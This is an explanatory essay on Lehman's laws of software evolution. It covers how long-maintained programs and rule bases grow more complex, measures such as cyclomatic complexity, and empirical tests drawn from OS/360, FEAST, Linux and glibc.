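# Laws of software evolution and the growth of complexity in long-maintained programs

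## Programs, rule bases and what it means to understand them

Lehman's laws of software evolution, which the computer scientist Meir Lehman and his colleagues developed from the 1970s onwards, describe how computer programs change when they stay in use for years. According to the two laws that deal directly with complexity, a program that serves a real-world activity, such as a payroll system, has to keep changing, and the changes make it more complex unless somebody works to prevent this. Lehman called such programs E-type. A routine that computes square roots is not E-type, because its task stays the same and its programmer can finish it.

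The laws describe programs, but they are interesting largely because of what they imply for the people who maintain those programs. Maintainers have to understand a program to change it safely.

### Maintenance and legacy systems

Maintenance is the work people do on a program after delivering it. Code does not wear out, and only some of this work is repair. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2021), the final draft of the international standard on the subject, distinguishes five kinds. Corrective maintenance fixes problems already discovered, and preventive maintenance fixes hidden faults before they cause trouble in live use. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change, for example when an operating system upgrade forces changes in the applications that run on it. Additive maintenance adds new functions. Perfective maintenance improves what is already there,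 either for the users or for the programmers who will change the code next.

The boundaries are loose. Some organisations do not count adaptation as an enhancement, and a large enough addition becomes a development project of its own. Two organisations that do the same work can therefore report different amounts of maintenance.

After a team writes the first version of a program, any new law, operating system or user wish can lead to a request for change, for as long as anyone uses the program. A program that nobody uses gets no requests, so a long period of maintenance is a mark of success. Maintenance also accounts for most development costs in general, according to Levy and Feitelson's *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*. US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT and typically report that about 80 per cent of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems,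 according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress. That figure includes the cost of running the systems, so it does not show how much the agencies spend on changing code.

GAO picked 11 systems as most in need of modernisation from 69 old ones that the agencies put forward. The 11 are between 23 and 60 years old, and eight of them use outdated programming languages. Two at the Treasury, aged 51 and 59, run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people have the skills to support. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

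Programmers call a system of this sort a legacy system. Bennett (1995), in *Legacy systems*, informally defined the term as large software "that we don't know how to cope with" but that is vital to the organisation. Such software is usually old and built with outdated techniques, but the definition depends on whether people can cope with it, so an old program that its owners could easily change would not qualify.

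### Rules, facts and an inference engine

Most programs consist of procedures, which are lists of instructions that the computer carries out in an order set by the programmer. Rule-based systems are built differently. Davis and King's 1977 overview, *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divides them into three parts: a set of rules (the rule base), a store of facts, and a program that applies the rules to the facts (the inference engine).

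One of their examples is MYCIN, a 1970s system that advised doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN stores each fact with a number from −1 (the evidence rules it out) to 1 (the evidence confirms it). Partway through a case, the stored facts might include that organism 1 is *E. coli* (0.8), that culture 2 came from blood (1.0) and that organism 1 is sensitive to penicillin (−1.0).

A production rule is an IF-THEN statement about such facts. A typical rule in MYCIN might read: IF the culture came from blood and the organism is gram-positive and definitely aerobic, THEN there is fairly good evidence that it belongs to a particular species. Gram-positive means that the organism holds a standard laboratory dye. When these conditions are met, MYCIN would record the species as a likely identity for the organism, with a certainty of 0.6. A doctor who has never programmed can understand this rule well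 enough to disagree with it.

In the simplest design, the inference engine runs in a loop. It compares the rules with the stored facts, selects one rule whose conditions match, carries out its action, and starts again with the changed facts. When several rules match, it needs a method of choosing between them, called conflict resolution. Davis and King illustrate the loop with a toy system of two rules. Rule 1 adds the symbol BB if the store contains DD and an expression that begins with EE. Rule 2 adds CC and DD if the store contains XX. At the start the store contains no DD, so only Rule 2 matches. Rule 2 adds DD, so Rule 1 matches on the next round and adds BB. Rule 1 does not mention Rule 2, yet in this run it could act only because Rule 2 had acted first.

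MYCIN works backwards, from a question about the patient to the rules whose actions could answer it, but its rules still affect one another through the stored facts, whereas one piece of code in a procedural program calls another by name. This indirect interaction between rules makes a rule base easy to extend. The developers of MYCIN and the chemistry system DENDRAL improved their systems by adding rules or changing them one at a time, and maintaining a rule base consists mostly of this work.

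### Complexity in the text

Structural complexity is a property of the program text that depends on how many parts and branches it has and how far the parts depend on each other. Two people who apply the same measure to the same text get the same number, whatever they know about the program.

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, defined it as the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and showed that one can obtain it by counting the decisions and adding one. Davis and King print a procedure of five lines that adds two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, by counting. In plain English it runs as follows:

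1. Set *count* to 0 and *total* to *b*.
2. If *count* equals *a*, stop and give *total* as the answer.
3. Add 1 to *count*.
4. Add 1 to *total*.
5. Go back to line 2.

To add 4 and 2, the procedure starts with a total of 2, goes round the loop four times and stops at 6. It contains one decision, in line 2, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2. One path leads straight to the answer and the other goes through the loop. McCabe's general formula gives the same result. It applies to a graph of the procedure, with a node for each stretch of code that runs without branching and an edge for each possible step from one stretch to another. The complexity is *v* = *e* − *n* + 2*p*, where *e* is the number of edges, *n* the number of nodes and *p* the number of separate graphs. Here there are four nodes (line 1, line 2, lines 3 to 5, and the exit) and four edges, so *v* = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. Only decisions affect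 the figure, so deleting line 3 would leave the complexity at 2, even though the procedure would then never stop unless *a* was 0.

McCabe wanted to find code with too many branches to test. He gave the example of a 50-line program made up of 25 consecutive IF statements. Each IF doubles the number of possible routes, so the program can have up to 33.5 million routes, although its cyclomatic complexity is only 26. He suggested a cyclomatic complexity limit of 10 for a single module, and called this limit reasonable "but not magical".

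Critics doubt that cyclomatic complexity adds much to a count of lines. Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, argued that for a large class of software it is only a stand-in for length, and often a worse predictor. Feitelson (2023), in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension*, reports the reply from the measure's defenders that complexity and length rise together when totalled over large amounts of code, but individual functions of similar length differ widely in complexity. The dispute matters for studies of ageing programs because a program's total cyclomatic complexity will usually rise as it gets longer, whether or not its code has become more tangled.

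Coupling is the degree to which one part of a program depends on others, so that a change in one place may force changes elsewhere. Cyclomatic complexity does not measure coupling, because the figure for a collection of routines is the sum of the figures for each. McCabe counted every condition in a compound test separately, so the MYCIN rule, as a single IF statement with three conditions, would score 4. The score would be the same whether no other rule used the fact it records or two hundred did.

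### Understanding in a person

Program comprehension is both what a person can correctly explain or predict about a program and the work of reaching that understanding. Feitelson cites two studies in which developers spent 58 and 70 per cent of their time comprehending code, and only about 5 per cent editing it. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, distinguishes comprehension, which a person achieves to some degree, from comprehensibility, which is a quality of the code. He also divides the meaning of code into what it does, what it should do, and what its author intended. A reader can understand one of these correctly while misunderstanding another.

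A program's measured complexity does not always match how hard it is to understand. Feitelson describes two versions of a function that replaces each pixel of an image with the median of its neighbourhood. One version checks whether each neighbouring pixel exists, repeating nearly the same code eight times. It has 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18. The other avoids the repetition and has 33 lines and a complexity of 13. Readers found the longer version easier, apparently because they could skim the remaining checks once they had understood the first. Comprehension can also fall without any change to the code, as when the only person who knew a program leaves.

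Comprehension is also much harder to measure. Wyrich found that hardly any experimenters define it before testing it, and that the few studies comparing common measures mostly found no correlation between them, so two experiments on "understanding" may have measured different things.

Local understanding is knowing what one function or rule does on its own, while whole-system understanding is being able to predict what the full program will do in a new case and what a change to it will alter. Programmers working on an existing system need a good deal of whole-system understanding. *Rasoi* (2026), a paper on tools for reviewing code changes, gives examples of the questions they ask: where a behaviour is located, how the components relate, and what else a change might affect.

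Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers about this difference and then ran a survey. They concluded that nobody can understand a large system in the way an expert understands a function. An expert may be able to follow every path through a function of average complexity and predict its output, but a large system has too much code for that. People who know such a system well know its components, how control and data pass between them, and why the designers arranged them that way. They treat many of the parts as black boxes, knowing what they do but not how they work. This is evidence of how experienced people describe their own understanding, but Levy and Feitelson did not test whether the interviewees' beliefs about their systems were true.

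Their conclusion goes against older work by von Mayrhauser and Vans, who watched professionals maintain large programs in the 1990s and assumed a continuum from short snippets to full systems. If there is a continuum, researchers can learn something about a million-line system from an experiment with a twenty-line snippet. They can learn little from such an experiment if system comprehension is a different activity, and have to study people working on whole systems instead.

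Individual rules in a rule base are easy to read, so it is easy to overlook the gap between understanding each rule and understanding how the whole program behaves. Davis and King, who think highly of rule-based systems, warn that even for very simple tasks the overall behaviour "may not be at all evident" from a review of the rules.

How well a program is understood also depends on who is reading it. The programmer who wrote a piece of code knows what it was for, at least for a while. The current team has the code, some experience of how the program fails, and perhaps a few documents, although Levy and Feitelson found that design documents often do not exist or have lost developers' trust. An outsider, such as an auditor or a new recruit, may have only the code. Feitelson describes the reader's task as reconstructing ideas from instructions, and he points out that names one developer finds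 meaningful can mislead another. A programmer's sincere report that their own code is clear is therefore weak evidence that others will find it clear.

The people who wrote a program eventually retire or die. A programmer who was 25 when the oldest system on GAO's list was new would now be about 85. A large program also has many authors, each of whom wrote a part of it, so perhaps none of them ever understood the whole.

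Lehman's laws therefore raise two questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether complexity grows as people maintain programs. Researchers can settle this by measuring the program text alone, release after release. The second is whether people understand a program less well as its complexity grows. To answer this, researchers have to study what people get wrong, how long they take, and what their changes break.

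If maintenance makes programs too complex for their maintainers to follow, then writing a system line by line or rule by rule ensures at most that people understand each part when they write it. Somebody would have to keep working to understand the system as a whole or as it changes, so human authorship alone would not provide the understanding that some people hope it will.

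## Lehman's laws: what they say and how they were derived

Lehman's laws grew out of a study of how IBM wrote its programs. Lehman, then a researcher at the company, spent nine months on it in 1968 and 1969, hoping to make IBM's programming more effective. His report was confidential. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of the research that followed, reports that IBM paid it little attention and did not change its practices. But the study led to Lehman's collaboration with Laszlo Belady, another IBM researcher (Lehman and Ramil, *Software Evolution*, 2003).

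The two men examined the release records of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's large computers. By the mid-1970s it was about twelve years old, and IBM had sent its users more than twenty releases. Lehman presented three laws in 1974, in his inaugural lecture as a professor at Imperial College London. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, restated them with the evidence:

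1. Continuing change: a system in use keeps changing until its owners find it cheaper to freeze it and build a new one.
2. Increasing entropy: a system becomes less structured over time unless somebody works to prevent this.
3. Statistically smooth growth: measurements of a system look erratic from one release to the next, but follow regular trends in the long run.

### What the OS/360 records measured

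For each release, Belady and Lehman had data on the size of the system, the number of modules that programmers had added, deleted or changed, the release date, the staff and machine time, and the cost. A module is a separate piece of a program that does a particular job. They left out the first release, because no outside users had yet reported faults in it, and another that was something of a side development. This left 21 sets of observations.

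Their equations use only four of these measurements: the release number, the days between releases, the size in modules, and the number of modules that programmers worked on, or "handled", for that release. They do not include staff time or cost. The records contained nothing about the structure of the code.

The second law is about complexity, but Belady and Lehman had no direct measure of it. They instead used the share of all modules that programmers handled for a release, a definition they called "clearly inadequate". This share rose steeply. Their best-fitting formula, 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², where *R* is the release number, gives about 14 per cent for the earliest releases and 67 per cent for release 21.

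They took the rise as support for the second law. In a tangled program one change forces others, so programmers have to open more modules to make it. But the share also rises when a team puts more work into each release, as the OS/360 team did. It handled about 11 modules a day throughout the period while the gaps between releases grew longer, so it handled more modules per release whether or not the code had become more tangled. Complexity may have lengthened the gaps, but these figures cannot show that it did.

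The growth of OS/360 can also be interpreted in two ways. It was roughly linear when plotted by release number, at about 200 modules a release, but it slowed when plotted by date because the releases came further apart.

The largest releases provide more concrete evidence that growth caused trouble. OS/360 grew by more than about 400 modules in a single release three times. After the first, IBM had to put out an unplanned release to clean up the system. The other two brought long delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them, release 20, the system split into at least two systems. These are only three cases, and they show the effects of growing too fast in one step, which is not quite the gradual decay that the second law describes.

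### From entropy to complexity

Lehman reworded the second law several times. In the 1974 version, entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, grows over time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002) described the law as a reworking of the second law of thermodynamics. In 1978 Lehman replaced entropy with complexity, "which reflects deteriorating structure", and made the increase depend on continuous change to a large program. The 1996 version, which omits the references to large programs and deteriorating structure, is that complexity increases as a program evolves, "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it".

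The new wording changed the stated cause of the decay. Under the 1974 law, a program left untouched for ten years should have become more disordered, whereas in the later versions a program becomes more complex only if people change it. This fits better with the fact that code does not wear out.

None of the versions specifies how to measure complexity. Belady and Lehman hoped to build a measure from the mathematics of information and entropy, and in 1976 they described complexity as one of the most frequently used but still undefined concepts in their work. According to Herraiz and colleagues, Lehman distinguished three levels of complexity in 1974. Internal complexity concerns the structure of the code, intrinsic complexity concerns the dependencies between the parts of a program, and external complexity is how understandable the code is to somebody who has its documentation. "Complexity"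 in the law can therefore mean either the program's structure or how hard the program is to understand, so measurements of the code alone test only part of what Lehman had in mind.

By 1996 there were eight laws. Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, applied all of them to E-type programs. In plain words, they are:

1. Continuing change: people must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
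2. Increasing complexity: a program becomes more complex as it evolves, unless somebody works to hold its complexity steady or reduce it.
3. Self-regulation: the process of changing a program regulates itself, so measurements of the process and the product vary around stable averages.
4. Conservation of organisational stability: the average rate of effective work on a program stays the same throughout its life.
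5. Conservation of familiarity: successive releases contain about the same amount of change.
6. Continuing growth: developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.
7. Declining quality: users will see a program as getting worse unless its owners maintain it rigorously and adapt it to its changing surroundings.
8. Feedback system: the people who write, manage, sell and use a program all react to each other, and nobody can improve the process much without taking these reactions into account.

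The laws overlap a good deal. The first and sixth explain where changes to a program come from, the second describes their effect on it, and the fourth limits the staff time available to deal with that effect.

### Why the laws cover only E-type programs

Lehman first applied the laws to large programs, but any dividing line, such as 100,000 lines of code, was arbitrary, and two programs of similar size could behave differently. For a while he defined a large program as one whose developers worked in at least two management groups. In 1980 he stopped using size as the criterion and sorted programs into three classes.

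People judge an S-type program, such as the square-root routine mentioned earlier, only by whether it satisfies a fixed specification. A P-type program tackles a problem that can be stated exactly but is impractical to solve exactly, so its programmers have to settle for an approximation. Chess is such a problem because its rules are complete and never change, but no computer can examine every possible game. P-type programs can improve as their programmers understand the problem better, although the problem stays the same. People judge an E-type program, such as a payroll system, by how well it serves them in practice.

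Lehman and Ramil (2001) later set the P class aside in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, reasoning that most of its members could go into one of the other two classes.

The laws do not apply to S-type programs because nothing that happens in the world can make such a program wrong. It is finished once its programmer has shown that it meets the specification. People sometimes change the specification, which gives programmers a new one to meet, and they may well meet it by modifying the old program. Lehman and Ramil give the example of compilers, which translate a programming language into machine instructions and need changing when the language changes.

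An E-type program has no complete specification, because the activity it serves has no clear boundary. Its programmers have to leave most of the world out, so they make assumptions, many without noticing. A payroll program might assume that every employee has one job and one bank account. Each assumption may be reasonable at first, but some later become false. The program speeds this up, because people change how they work once they have it.

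Lehman defined the E class by a program's purpose, not by whether it changes, so the first law is not true merely by definition. The boundary of the class is still imprecise, and Lehman and Ramil wrote in 2001 that the classes needed formal definitions. They also argued that an S-type component takes on E-type characteristics once it runs inside an E-type system. This argument protects the laws from the objection that large systems contain many S-type parts, but it also makes it harder to name a working program that the laws do not cover.

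### How each change makes the next one harder

The reasoning behind the second law starts with users, who ask for changes because the world has changed, because they have thought of new uses for the program, or because the first version left out something they now have to do by hand.

Each change then disturbs the program's structure. Suppose one module of a payroll program calculates overtime, and a new law caps overtime for some grades of staff. The overtime module now needs each employee's grade, which another module stores, so a programmer connects the two. The designers had no reason to plan for this connection. Anyone who later changes the list of grades has to remember that overtime depends on it. According to Lehman and Ramil, changes tend to fit the original design less and less well as a system ages, so such connections accumulate.

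The number of possible connections between modules grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. A program with 100 modules has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. Most pairs will never interact, so these figures are upper limits on the number of connected pairs, not estimates.

As a program's structure gets worse, programmers need longer to work out what a change will affect and longer to test it, and they make more mistakes. By then the original designers may have left. Fixing those mistakes requires more changes, which can introduce new faults. Belady and Lehman found that when the OS/360 team worked faster, it handled a larger share of the modules. They suggested that hurried maintainers were removing the symptoms of faults and leaving the causes in place, and some people who had worked on the system agreed.

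Belady and Lehman also built a mathematical model of repair. Each round of repairs leaves some of the old faults in place and introduces some new ones, so every group of faults splits into two groups with different histories. One group becomes two after one round and 64 after six. A team that wants to repair the system properly has to know these histories, so its task gets harder even if the total number of faults stays the same. But Belady and Lehman defined a group in a way that means the number of groups can never go down. The model shows how complexity might grow, but it doesn't test the law because it assumes that growth.

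A team can resist this decay by doing anti-regressive work, Lehman's term for work that adds no features but keeps a program well structured and documented. Examples include removing dead code, reorganising modules and updating documents. Kahen, Lehman and colleagues explain in *An Approach to System Dynamics Modelling of Aspects of the Global Software* that Lehman adapted the term from the economist William Baumol. Lehman used Baumol's word "progressive" for work that adds to or improves what a program does.

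Progressive work (*P*) and anti-regressive work (*A*) compete for the same staff. Belady and Lehman expressed this as a budget, *B* = *P* + *A* + *C*, where *C* is the extra work the team has to do because it neglected *A* in the past. Programmers now call this kind of extra future work technical debt when it comes from earlier design shortcuts.

Suppose that a team has 100 units of staff time a year, and that each unit spent on features (progressive work) requires a quarter of a unit of upkeep (anti-regressive work) to stop complexity from growing. A careful team spends 80 units a year on features and 20 on upkeep. A second team skips upkeep and spends all 100 units on features in the first year, leaving 25 units of upkeep undone. If each undone unit takes up one extra unit of staff time in every later year, the second team has only 75 units for features in year two and about 56 in year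 three. It has spent more on features than the careful team after two years (175 units to 160), but less after three (231 to 240). These numbers are invented, but they show why a manager whose targets run for only a year or two might reasonably choose to neglect upkeep.

Belady and Lehman thought managers would find it hard to encourage anti-regressive work because it brings no direct benefit in the short term. In their computer simulation of the budget, managers neglected this upkeep until feature work slowed down, then spent heavily on it, and then relaxed again. The simulated program grew in waves, much as OS/360 had done, and its complexity still rose in the long run. Kahen and colleagues note, however, that beyond some point a team would gain more by spending its time on features than on upkeep.

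### Turski's model of growth

In 1996 Władysław Turski, a computer scientist at Warsaw University, put the argument about slowing growth into a single formula:

*S*(*i*+1) = *S*(*i*) + *E*/*S*(*i*)²

*S*(*i*) is the number of modules in release *i*, and *E* is a constant. One can think of *E* as the amount of work that goes into each release, which the fourth law holds to be steady, and of *S*² as the complexity that the work has to overcome. If a program starts with 100 modules and *E* is 200,000, it grows as follows:

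| Size before the release | Modules added | Size after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 / 100² = 20 | 120 |
| 120 | 200,000 / 120² ≈ 14 | 134 |
| 134 | 200,000 / 134² ≈ 11 | 145 |
| 145 | 200,000 / 145² ≈ 10 | 155 |

The same amount of work adds half as many modules in the fourth release as in the first.

The size grows roughly as the cube root of the release number, which follows from cubing both sides of the formula. The cube of the new size is *S*³ + 3*E*, plus two terms that become small as *S* grows, so each release adds about 3*E*, or 600,000, to the cube of the size. After *i* releases, the size is about the cube root of 100³ + 600,000*i*. Doubling the size multiplies its cube by eight. In this example, the program takes 11 releases to go from 100 modules to 200, and about 93 more to reach 400.

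Researchers tried the formula on real programs in FEAST (Feedback, Evolution And Software Technology), a project that Lehman led at Imperial College from 1996, using data from several companies. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (1997), Lehman, Ramil and colleagues applied it to FW, a financial transaction system made by Logica. They had data on about 100 releases and used 21 of them, over which FW grew from 977 modules to 2,699.

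They estimated *E* by rearranging the formula. For any two successive releases, *E* is the number of modules added times the square of the earlier size, and they averaged these values. With the average from only the first six releases, the formula gave sizes for all 21 that were off by about 75 modules on average, or less than 3 per cent of the final size. This is a good result for a formula with one constant. A straight line had to be fitted to many more releases to be as accurate.

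The individual values of *E* are far from constant, however. FW did not grow between releases 9 and 10, so *E* is 0 for that step, while the jump of 381 modules at release 20 gives a value of about 2 billion. Once Lehman and colleagues used all 21 releases, the curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line. FW added 925 modules in the first ten steps and 797 in the next ten, nearly half of them in a single release. From these sizes alone, one could reasonably doubt that growth was slowing.

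Lehman and colleagues preferred the curve partly because it agreed with the second and fourth laws and partly because no system can grow forever. These may be good reasons for choosing a model, but a curve chosen because it agrees with the second law is weak evidence for that law. FEAST found similar curves for two systems from Lucent Technologies, and for one from the computer maker ICL after splitting that system's history into two segments. Lehman (1998) acknowledged in *FEAST/1 Final Report* that a straight line was the better fit for OS/360, the system that had led to the laws.

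### Can anybody test the second law?

Critics objected to the word "law" from the start. They argued that programmers and managers decide how a program changes, and that better education might lead them to decide differently. Lehman replied that the laws describe economic and organisational pressures that individual programmers cannot control, much as a trader cannot control supply and demand. In 1982, M. J. Lawrence argued that the analysis behind the laws was not statistically significant. Lehman answered that he had never derived them from statistical models, since even his best case had only about twenty data points. He admitted that he had chosen the word "law" partly on strong intuition.

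If the laws did not come from a statistical analysis, as this reply implies, a flaw in the analysis does not refute them, but the analysis does not support them much either.

A more serious problem for the second law is the condition "unless work is done". If a program does not become more complex, a defender of the law can reply that somebody must have worked to prevent it. No observation can count against the law unless researchers can independently measure how much work people did.

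The second law of thermodynamics has a similar condition but does not have this problem. The inside of a refrigerator can become more ordered because a motor does work on it, and we can measure the electricity the motor uses. If a refrigerator cooled its contents with no power supply or other outside influence, physicists would have to give up the law. Lehman's law has no comparable way to measure the work done to control complexity.

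Some of the other laws were easier to refute because they made definite predictions, and Lehman changed them. The 1996 version of the fifth law was that releases contain a constant amount of change. In 2001, after FEAST had collected more data, Lehman and Ramil restated it so that the average growth per release tends to decline. They also revised the fourth law so that the work rate could be constant for only part of a system's life. The wording of the second law changed little during FEAST, which could mean that the law is true or that the project did not really test it.

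Published accounts of FEAST disagree about the evidence for the second law. Herraiz and colleagues report that it was the only one of the eight laws that the project could not confirm, because it lacked the data. In FEAST's own publications, however, Lehman and colleagues marked the law as supported in 1997. In the 1998 final report, Lehman named the fourth law as the one with too little evidence, and in 2001 Lehman and Ramil included the second law among six that were consistent with the data.

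The support in these papers is indirect. FEAST's researchers inferred from slowing growth that complexity was rising, and did not measure it in the code. Growth could also slow because a company cuts staff or users want fewer new features. To rule out a cut in staff, the researchers would have needed to know that the amount of work stayed constant. That is the fourth law, and the final report found insufficient evidence for it.

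Lehman himself argued that growth slows whether or not a team does anti-regressive work, because neglecting it lets complexity get in the way and doing it leaves less time for features. Slower growth therefore cannot show which happened, and if the team did the work, complexity might not have risen at all. Herraiz and colleagues are right in substance that FEAST lacked the data to confirm the second law.

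By 2003 Lehman and Ramil wrote that the laws' validity no longer needed demonstration, only their "domain of relevance". That position would be reasonable for a theory that had already passed severe tests, but it was premature for the second law because it allows people to treat any counterexample as a program outside the domain.

The law would become testable if teams recorded the hours they spent on anti-regressive work in each release. They would have to classify the hours by purpose before anybody knew the effect on complexity, because otherwise they might label only the work that had succeeded as "anti-regressive". Researchers would also have to choose a measure of complexity in advance, preferably one that does not simply rise with the length of the program. The law would then predict that complexity should rise in releases with many changes and no anti-regressive hours, and that it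 should rise more slowly, or fall, as the share of those hours goes up. If many programs changed heavily for years without such work and became no more complex, the law would be false.

Such records are hard to keep. The standard categories of maintenance do not help much, because perfective maintenance includes improvements for users as well as for programmers. A good programmer also does some anti-regressive work while adding a feature, by taking an extra hour to fit it in neatly, and is unlikely to log that hour separately.

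Kahen and colleagues avoided having to choose a measure of complexity. In their simulation, productivity falls when anti-regressive work (upkeep) lags behind progressive work. They assumed this relation, but a company with good records of hours and completed changes could test it. The test would show whether neglecting upkeep makes changes take more work, which is mostly what managers want to know, but not whether tangled code was the reason.

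A weaker claim is that teams seldom do enough anti-regressive work in practice, so most programs become more complex as they age. This claim could easily turn out to be false, and researchers can test it by measuring successive releases, without any record of hours worked.

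## Release histories: whether complexity grows as programs age

To find out whether most programs become more complex as they age, researchers need old versions of the code and a way to measure them. For a long time few researchers could get the code, and even Lehman and Belady had to rely on figures from companies. Open-source developers made code available by publishing every release and often a record of every edit.

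Some researchers plot a program's size across its releases and infer from the shape of the curve whether complexity is slowing its growth. Others measure the complexity of the code in each release. Much of the published case against the second law (increasing complexity) relies on growth curves, which are weaker evidence than direct measurements.

### Inferring complexity from growth

Turski's formula predicts that growth slows as complexity rises. Researchers, including the FEAST team, have often inferred complexity from growth, taking slow growth as a sign that complexity is rising and fast growth as a sign that it is not.

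Pirzada's 1988 doctoral thesis, which Herraiz and colleagues summarise, compared the three branches into which the operating system Unix had split. It covered nine versions of the original research branch from Bell Labs, released between 1971 and 1987, an academic branch from the University of California at Berkeley, and a commercial branch that a small support group in the Bell System developed from 1983 to 1986. All three grew, but growth slowed only in the commercial branch and accelerated in the academic one. Pirzada concluded that commercial pressure limits growth and makes a program's structure decay faster. However, the commercial versions cover only about three years, and a small group with a limited budget might slow down for other reasons.

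Researchers disagree even about the early results. Herraiz and colleagues count Lawrence's 1982 study as support for the second law, but Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, report that Lawrence found little evidence for any law except the first. Lawrence measured complexity by programmers' productivity and by the share of modules they handled, the same stand-in that Belady and Lehman used for OS/360.

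The best-known challenge to the laws came from Linux. In *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), Godfrey and Tu examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It had grown from about 200,000 lines of code in 1994 to more than two million. They found that it had been growing at a "super-linear" rate for several years, adding code faster and faster, although they had expected growth to slow as the kernel became bigger and more complex.

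Lehman called Linux an anomaly. He had counted modules, and he objected to Godfrey and Tu's use of lines of code, which he thought depended too much on each programmer's taste and habits. Herraiz and colleagues correctly reply that Lehman never specified how to measure the laws, and that counts of files and of lines have given comparable results in very large samples. The choice of time scale may matter more than the measure of size. Lehman usually plotted size against release number, while Godfrey and Tu plotted it against the date, and OS/360's growth looked steady or slowing depending on which was used.

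A stronger objection is that more and more people were working on Linux. Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, argue that growth cannot keep accelerating unless the team expands, and that Linux found ways to expand its team. (FLOSS stands for free, open-source software.) Turski's own formula shows why this matters. In the earlier example, growth slowed because the work that went into each release stayed constant. Suppose instead that new contributors join the same program and the work doubles with every release:

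| Size before the release | Work (*E*) | Modules added | Modules added per 200,000 units of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 120 | 400,000 | 28 | 14 |
| 148 | 800,000 | 37 | 9 |
| 185 | 1,600,000 | 47 | 6 |

Growth accelerates, even though a unit of work in the fourth release produces less than a third of what it did in the first. A program can therefore grow quickly while its complexity rises. Researchers would have to measure growth per unit of work to use it as evidence about complexity.

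Fernández-Ramil and colleagues tried something like this in 2009 for 11 large open-source programs, by counting the months in which each contributor was active. They concluded, as Herraiz and colleagues report, that complexity was not slowing growth. This is better evidence than a growth curve alone, but a month with one small correction counts as much as a month of full-time work.

Stefan Koch's study of 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge is by far the largest. Koch fitted a curve to the number of lines in each project and found that growth was accelerating in about 40 per cent of them. The rest grew steadily or slowed down, which seems consistent with the laws. However, 67.5 per cent of the projects had a single developer, and many projects on the site had been abandoned. An abandoned program stops growing, so its curve flattens whether or not its code is complex. Herraiz and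 colleagues therefore set the small projects aside and conclude that most programs that are still evolving grow at an accelerating rate, contrary to the laws. But the accelerating projects typically had many participants, so a growing workforce could also explain this result.

Some of the acceleration may also come from how researchers join versions into a single growth curve. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (2010), Israeli and Feitelson studied 810 versions of Linux released over 14 years. They found that the kernel's growth stopped accelerating at about version 2.5 and was linear afterward. Until then, its developers had kept a stable branch for corrections only and another for new features, and the growth pattern changed when they moved to a single branch. Israeli and Feitelson also found that the earlier curve consisted of several straight segments. According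 to Neamtiu and colleagues, Izurieta and Bieman similarly found that no single branch of Linux or FreeBSD, another operating system, grew faster than linearly, but that a jump in size from one branch to the next can look like acceleration.

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues studied glibc, a library of basic functions that nearly all Linux systems use. It allows a fairer test because its core team stayed small. From 1991 to 2011, usually between two and six people a month changed its official code. The library grew by about 1,400 lines a month until 1994 and by about 7,500 a month from 1995 to 2005, and then stopped growing. The researchers attribute the halt to a new stage in the project, in which the developers mostly fixed faults.

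The eleven years of steady growth are evidence against Turski's model, which predicts that growth will slow. They do not refute it, because the core developers also added code written by outsiders, and the records do not show how much work those outsiders did.

### Total and average complexity

Researchers can measure the code itself without knowing how much work went into it, but they have to decide what to count. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues point out that the second law could refer to either the complexity of the whole program or the average complexity of its parts. Whole-program and average complexity often move in opposite directions.

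Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a cyclomatic complexity of 12, for a total of 120. Over the next few years, programmers add thirty short functions with a complexity of 3 each. The total rises to 210 and the average falls from 12 to 5.25, although nobody has changed the original ten functions. The law will therefore appear to hold if researchers measure total complexity, but not if they measure the average.

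Whether the average or the total better reflects the burden on a reader depends on the job. A programmer correcting one of the original functions still has to read a function of complexity 12, so the lower average does not help. A programmer who does not yet know where the fault is now has to search forty functions instead of ten, and the total gives a better idea of that work. Someone working on the new functions can read each of them quickly, but may also have to know which old functions they depend on, and neither figure includes those dependencies.

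For day-to-day maintenance, it would make sense to weight each function by how often people change it. Neamtiu and colleagues found that most changes affect a small fraction of the code. If 80 per cent of the changes in this example go to the ten old functions, the weighted average complexity is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.2, nearly twice the unweighted average.

Programmers can also change a program's total and average complexity without changing any of its decisions. A function of cyclomatic complexity 12 contains 11 decisions. If a programmer splits it into four functions, the decisions remain, but the measure adds one for each function, so the total rises from 12 to 15 while the average falls from 12 to 3.75. Readers may find the four short functions easier to follow than the long one, or harder because they have to move between them.

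Averages can also mislead because measurements of code are usually very uneven, with a few modules scoring far higher than the rest, as Mens (2016) warns in *Research trends in structural software complexity*. Vasa and colleagues therefore applied the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to a range of Java and C# programs. They found that the inequality between modules was high and changed little from release to release. However, the coefficient is the same whether a program's modules are all equally simple or all equally complex.

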